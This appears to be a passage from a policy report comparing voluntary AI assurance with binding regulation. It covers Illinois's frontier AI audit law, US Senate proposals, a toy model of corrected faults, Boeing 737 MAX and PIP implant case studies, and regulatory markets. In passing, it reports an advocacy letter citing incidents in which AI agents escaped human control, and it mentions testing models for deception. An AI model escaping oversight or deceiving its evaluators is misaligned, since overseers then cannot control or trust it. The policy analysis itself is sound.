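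Frontier developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding year must retain an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must also publish a safety framework and update it every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what this framework must cover, including catastrophic risks, cyber security, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models.

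The auditor can check the company's conduct against its framework, but as with ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets many of the criteria itself. Suppose a developer promises to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before staff start using it. The auditor can compare the date of each test with the date when staff gained access. But if the framework allows staff to use a model for three months before the test, an auditor who checks only whether the company followed the framework will find nothing wrong with that delay.

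Illinois's AI safety law specifies what auditors can access and which of their results the developer must publish. Developers must keep each audit report for the life of the model plus five years, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). From 1 January 2027, large developers must also file disclosure statements.

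Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties reach $3 million per violation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy that described the bill before the governor signed it. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.015% of revenue, one two-hundredth of the EU's 3%. Paying the penalty might well be cheaper than delaying a launch by a week, though repeated violations would cost more and a public finding could frighten customers.

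### Whether there are enough auditors

Tech Jacks Solutions also objects that there aren't yet enough of the auditors this law requires. If developers can't find competent auditors, they may hire whoever is available, and the state will receive reports that look reassuring but mean little.

Illinois may need fewer auditors than the objection suggests, because few companies are large enough for the requirement to apply. If there are eight of them and each audit takes ten people three months, the audits require 20 person-years of work a year, a small share of what the field's few hundred full-time specialists could do. Much of a compliance audit is also checking records and approvals, which accountancy and cyber security firms already know how to do. A legal duty gives these firms a reason to train more staff, since they can count on having clients.

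This reply addresses the number of auditors better than their skill or independence, which hiring more people won't fix. Europe's postponement of its high-risk rules also suggests that a deadline doesn't guarantee supply. Illinois could reduce this risk by limiting the first audits to questions that auditors can already answer, such as whether a company followed its own procedures, and adding harder ones as methods improve.

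### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace the Illinois audits or count towards them. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois will designate federal requirements that are at least as strict as its own, and a developer may then be able to comply with those instead.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask for proof, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), so developers would supply the evidence and officials would evaluate it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would let the government stop a release and would override state AI laws. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators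 consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that federal courts would also have a role.

On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would give oversight to a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill's penalties would reach $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

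Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Evaluators would not need a licence, which makes the draft less strict for them than California's rules, under which some auditors will have to register. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company planned to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

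The power to block a release depends heavily on who has to prove what. Under a duty of care, a developer that can't show it took reasonable steps can be found in breach, even if nobody knows how dangerous its model is. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove imminent danger, so the same uncertainty would favour the developer. Even METR's team inside Anthropic found much of the evidence ambiguous, and a government with less access would struggle to prove its case in court. The stricter test protects developers from officials who might block a model on weak evidence or for political reasons.

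None of these proposals had become law by early December. On 10 September, Gold (2026) wrote that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups were still urging Senate leaders to make independent audits mandatory and to let states go further than federal law. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

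## Voluntary assurance and binding regulation compared

In any AI bill it takes up, Congress will have to decide what to require of developers and what to leave to voluntary schemes. Part of the choice is between thorough checks on a few willing developers and weaker checks on all developers.

### Point by point

| | Voluntary assurance | Binding regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The company, its customers or a standards body | Legislators and regulators, who often leave the details to standards bodies or the company |
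| Who takes part | Companies that expect to gain from it | Every company within the law's scope, if the authorities can find it |
| Access | Whatever the company agrees to | Whatever the law lets officials or auditors demand |
| Depth of checking | From a questionnaire to months of work inside the company | From the company's own declaration to an inspection of its data and code |
| Speed of revision | Weeks or months, though companies can also weaken the criteria that fast | Usually years |
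| Who bears the cost | Mostly the companies that volunteer | All the companies covered, plus taxpayers |
| Publicity | The company usually decides | The law decides, and may keep reports confidential |
| What follows a bad finding | The company may fix the fault, ignore it or end the arrangement | Orders, fines or removal from the market, if the authority acts |

Real schemes combine features of voluntary assurance and binding regulation. The EU's rules for hiring software are binding, but providers assess themselves. Illinois requires outside audits, but each developer writes much of the framework that its auditor applies. METR's work inside Anthropic is voluntary but goes deeper than the EU's self-assessments. A buyer who knows only that a check was compulsory therefore doesn't know who carried it out or how thorough it was.

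Who should set the criteria depends on whether people agree about the goal. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives the example of steam boilers, which sometimes exploded on riverboats and killed passengers. The Franklin Institute, a private body, produced safety standards for them in 1836, and no vote was needed because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. Bias in hiring is different, because measures of fairness conflict and choosing one is a political decision. Hadfield and Clark call it a "democratic deficit" when governments leave such choices to private committees.

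A legal right of access doesn't guarantee that assessors will get the evidence. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) cite a request by Michigan's state auditor for data about the unemployment agency's automated system. The agency relied on an outside developer for such data and failed to supply credible, complete records on time, which delayed later audits. Kalkar and colleagues, who work for organisations that evaluate AI, want a neutral body to settle disputes over access. They also want assessors to be free to report insufficient evidence, so that a company can't pass by withholding records.

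Binding rules can be quick and specific. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and a detailed technical standard followed in 2024. Hadfield and Clark report that the standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. But this is lenient, since a model can pass while answering one in 20 of the questions it should refuse. The standard's effect on the quality of Chinese systems is unknown.

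A law can also set the threshold for government action so high that few bad findings meet it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would let the government act only against an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyber attack. Hiring software that wrongly rejected thousands of women would not meet that threshold.

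### A simple model of corrected faults

Suppose 100 companies each sell one AI system, and some of the systems have serious faults. A company corrects a fault only if someone checks the system, the check finds the fault, and the company then acts. So:

share of faults corrected = coverage × detection × correction

Coverage is the share of all faults that are in systems someone checks. Detection is the share of those faults that the check finds, and correction is the share of detected faults that the company fixes. The numbers in the table are invented.

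| Approach | Coverage | Detection | Correction | Share of faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep voluntary audits | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 22% |
| Shallow mandatory checks | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 26% |
| Deep mandatory audits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 60% |

The voluntary audits find more than twice as large a share of the faults they look for as the shallow mandatory checks do, but they correct slightly fewer faults overall because they don't cover 60 companies. With these numbers, a mandatory check has to find only 26% of faults to match the voluntary audits.

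The coverage of 0.95 is based on a broad law and an authority that enforces it. New York City's law on hiring software is also mandatory, but it has a narrow scope and weak enforcement, so its real coverage may be far lower. The law also doesn't require employers to correct anything.

The model leaves out deterrence. A company that expects an audit may fix faults before the auditor arrives, or avoid creating them. This favours mandatory audits, because a company that never volunteers has no audit to prepare for.

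### Why volunteers are probably safer than average

The first row of the table assumes that the 40 companies that volunteer have 40% of the faults, but they probably have fewer. A careful company has less to repair after an audit and more to gain from showing customers that it differs from its rivals. A company that suspects it has a serious fault has a reason not to volunteer, because someone could later use the audit report to sue it.

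If each volunteer has one serious fault and each of the other 60 companies has two, the volunteers have 40 of the 160 faults. Coverage is then 0.25 instead of 0.40, and the voluntary audits correct only 14% of all faults. Brundage and colleagues add that careful companies bear the cost of these audits while the public remains exposed to the least careful companies.

Volunteers could also have more than their share of the faults if they have the largest and most complex systems. If each volunteer has two faults and each of the others has one, coverage rises to 0.57 and the audits correct 32% of all faults. This may be more realistic for catastrophic risks, which depend on the most capable models. A few companies build those models, and most of them signed the White House accord. Hiring software comes from many more vendors, so a voluntary scheme could easily miss the worst ones.

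If a deep audit costs £500,000 and a shallow check £50,000, auditing 95 systems in depth costs £47.5 million. If a regulator could identify the 20 systems that contain half of all faults, it could require deep audits of those and shallow checks of 75 others. This would correct 44% of faults for £13.75 million, which is almost three-quarters of the benefit of auditing all 95 in depth for less than a third of the cost. The EU and Canada set stricter requirements for higher-stakes systems for a similar reason, although neither can know in advance where the faults are.

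### The Boeing 737 MAX

A scheme that covers everyone can still fail if it detects few problems, as two disasters in other industries show. Both happened under binding rules, so they don't show whether a voluntary scheme would have done better or worse.

The Boeing 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS acted on a reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. False readings triggered it on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. The pilots couldn't regain control of either aircraft, and 346 people died.

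The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, relying for part of the work on Boeing employees it had authorised to check the design on its behalf. After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which describes failures of access and incentives at both the FAA and Boeing.

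The FAA didn't have the information it needed. Boeing had not classified MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, though federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test result, and no rule required it to.

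The employees who acted for the FAA could have closed this gap, but Boeing still paid their salaries. In 2016 one of them raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, which later contributed to both crashes. The employee didn't report the concerns to the FAA, and Boeing didn't change the design adequately. Boeing was under heavy pressure to keep to its schedule and compete with a new Airbus model.

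Competence was a problem too. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that its guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft models. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees, World of Aviation reported. Hiring more experts would not have been enough, because FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in other disputes with Boeing. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times even when the FAA retested the aircraft after the crashes.

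The watchdog also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet two aircraft of the certified model crashed within five months. Similarly, an AI developer could complete every document the law requires and still describe a risky new ability as a minor update, roughly as Boeing did with MCAS.

The comparison with AI has limits. Investigators can reconstruct a plane crash from wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash. Hiring software that rejects qualified women may cause no visible accident to investigate. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of agreed engineering methods, while AI regulators would often have to judge systems without such methods. The FAA also had an excellent safety record for many years while delegating work to manufacturers. The crashes are evidence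 against delegation without adequate independence or disclosure, but they don't prove that every form of delegation fails.

### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants in Europe and elsewhere. EU law required a notified body to approve them, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland examined the design documents and PIP's quality system, and PIP put the CE mark on its implants. But PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in the documents. At least 300,000 women received PIP implants.

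TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of implant ruptures.

The inspectors didn't need rare expertise. A laboratory could have analysed the gel in an implant from a hospital shelf, or an auditor could have compared PIP's purchases of medical gel with its implant sales. But TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined the company's business records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, or to make surprise visits, though they had to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules.

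PIP chose and paid its certifier, the same arrangement that led to false pollution reports in Gujarat. Announcing visits in advance may also have contributed, since even an inspector with a guaranteed income might have found nothing on such a visit. A 2017 EU regulation therefore requires notified bodies to visit device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples.

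A supplier of an AI system could commit a similar fraud by showing the assessor one model and giving customers another. In some ways this would be easier to catch than PIP's industrial gel. An assessor can send thousands of questions to a chatbot from an ordinary account without visiting a factory, and cryptographic proofs could show which model answered. But nobody has a description of a safe chatbot as precise as a chemist's description of the correct gel. PIP also knew what it was hiding, whereas AI developers may not know about their systems' worst faults, and a surprise visit can't uncover faults the company hasn't found.

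### The case for assurance first

Supporters of voluntary assurance argue that rules written today will soon be out of date because the technology is changing. A company and its assessor can change a test as soon as they find a flaw in it, whereas a legislature may take years to amend a law. Assessors also need time to learn which methods work. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes methods that are still changing and a field with few outside assessors.

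In *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) defend Malta's certification scheme on related grounds. Several of them worked for the authority that ran it, and two for the audit firm KPMG. They argue that a law on "AI" would have to define the term, and would cover harmless uses such as a program that learns someone's sleeping habits to save energy at home. They would make assurance voluntary by default and let each sector's regulator require it where the stakes are high. Malta's health authority, for example, required an audit of the national COVID-19 tracing app.

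Low participation is the most serious objection to this position. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that self-regulation creates "a floor that binds only the signatories".

Customers and insurers can make a voluntary check hard to avoid. Manufacturers put the safety mark of the testing company UL on 22 billion products a year, partly because buyers value it. But Brundage and colleagues note that full participation in product testing has often required legal mandates.

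Ellul and colleagues have a better reply, because their proposal already allows compulsory audits for critical uses. This approach works well for credit scoring or medical devices, where a regulator knows the activity and can specify what must not go wrong. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and no single regulator. Their 2021 argument explicitly covers only narrow AI and leaves more general systems for later work. That was understandable at the time, but it means their case for voluntary assurance doesn't extend to today's frontier models.

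### The case for mandatory standards

In September 2026, 20 organisations sent a letter urging the US Senate to make the government, rather than AI companies, responsible for setting safety standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) signed it alongside groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The signatories argued that voluntary promises were not enough, citing that summer's incidents, in which AI agents escaped human control, and the accounts of several whistleblowers. They said companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models, and that neither the public nor legislators could tell whether companies were keeping their commitments.

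The coalition welcomed the companies' recent steps towards transparency but warned that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". It wanted mandatory independent audits, more examination of models before companies deploy them, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

Critics reply that a government can't usefully require a test that nobody knows how to design. If Congress set a pass mark for deception now, it could lock in a poor test for years. A sudden testing requirement could also overwhelm the few competent assessors. In the model, if rushed assessors' detection rate fell from 0.7 to 0.3, the share of faults corrected would fall from 60% to 26%.

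But many useful duties don't depend on a settled test. A law can leave the pass marks until later and still require developers to report incidents, preserve records, admit an independent auditor and publish a summary. It can also delay audits to give the market time to grow. Illinois passed its law in 2026, but the audits start in 2028, according to Kalkar and colleagues. For frontier models, the coalition has the better argument about participation and disclosure, but its critics are right to be wary of setting pass marks early.

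### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose a third approach, which they first described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They accept that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, but don't want companies to choose the goals. In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome and private firms compete to find the best way to achieve it. Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.

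For the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, it would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome, such as high confidence that the model doesn't make it easier for people outside governments to produce certain toxins.
2. A public expert group licenses several private regulators whose testing methods appear good enough.
3. Every frontier developer must hire one of them. The developer can switch to another, but can't go without.
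4. The expert group keeps checking the private regulators, and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fall short.

The private regulators would have more power than ordinary auditors, since they could impose requirements on developers and, with the government's authorisation, collect fines. They would compete on cost and convenience, but Hadfield and Clark don't want them to compete on strictness, because every licensed regulator would have to achieve the same outcome. Countries with different goals could also license the same regulators, so a developer might satisfy several governments with one set of checks.

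The danger is that private regulators would compete by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite Boeing and the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as warnings about weak government oversight. They reply that a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies, and that regulators would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat.

This reply depends on the government being able to measure outcomes. It could compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different regulators and drop the worst regulator. It can't do that for biological attacks, because a lenient regulator and a strict one may both have no attacks on record until a disaster happens. The expert group would have to test the regulators another way, such as by giving them a model with a known dangerous ability and checking whether they find the ability.

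Frontier AI may also have too few developers to support competition among private regulators. If four regulators shared eight developers equally, each would have two clients and would lose half its income if one left. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition is hard to sustain in an industry with only two or three companies. Hiring software would suit their model better, because it has many more vendors and because regulators could measure some of its results.

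American proposals have adopted the idea of licensed private regulators, but not all of them require companies to use one. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a version in which companies opt in to checks by licensed organisations in return for a trusted signal and more legal clarity. Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 for a voluntary pilot with up to five such organisations. An opt-in scheme may improve the quality of audits, but it does not cover companies that choose not to join. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to undergo the checks every six months. Private regulators would have the fewest clients in this part of the industry, and the most reason to keep them happy.
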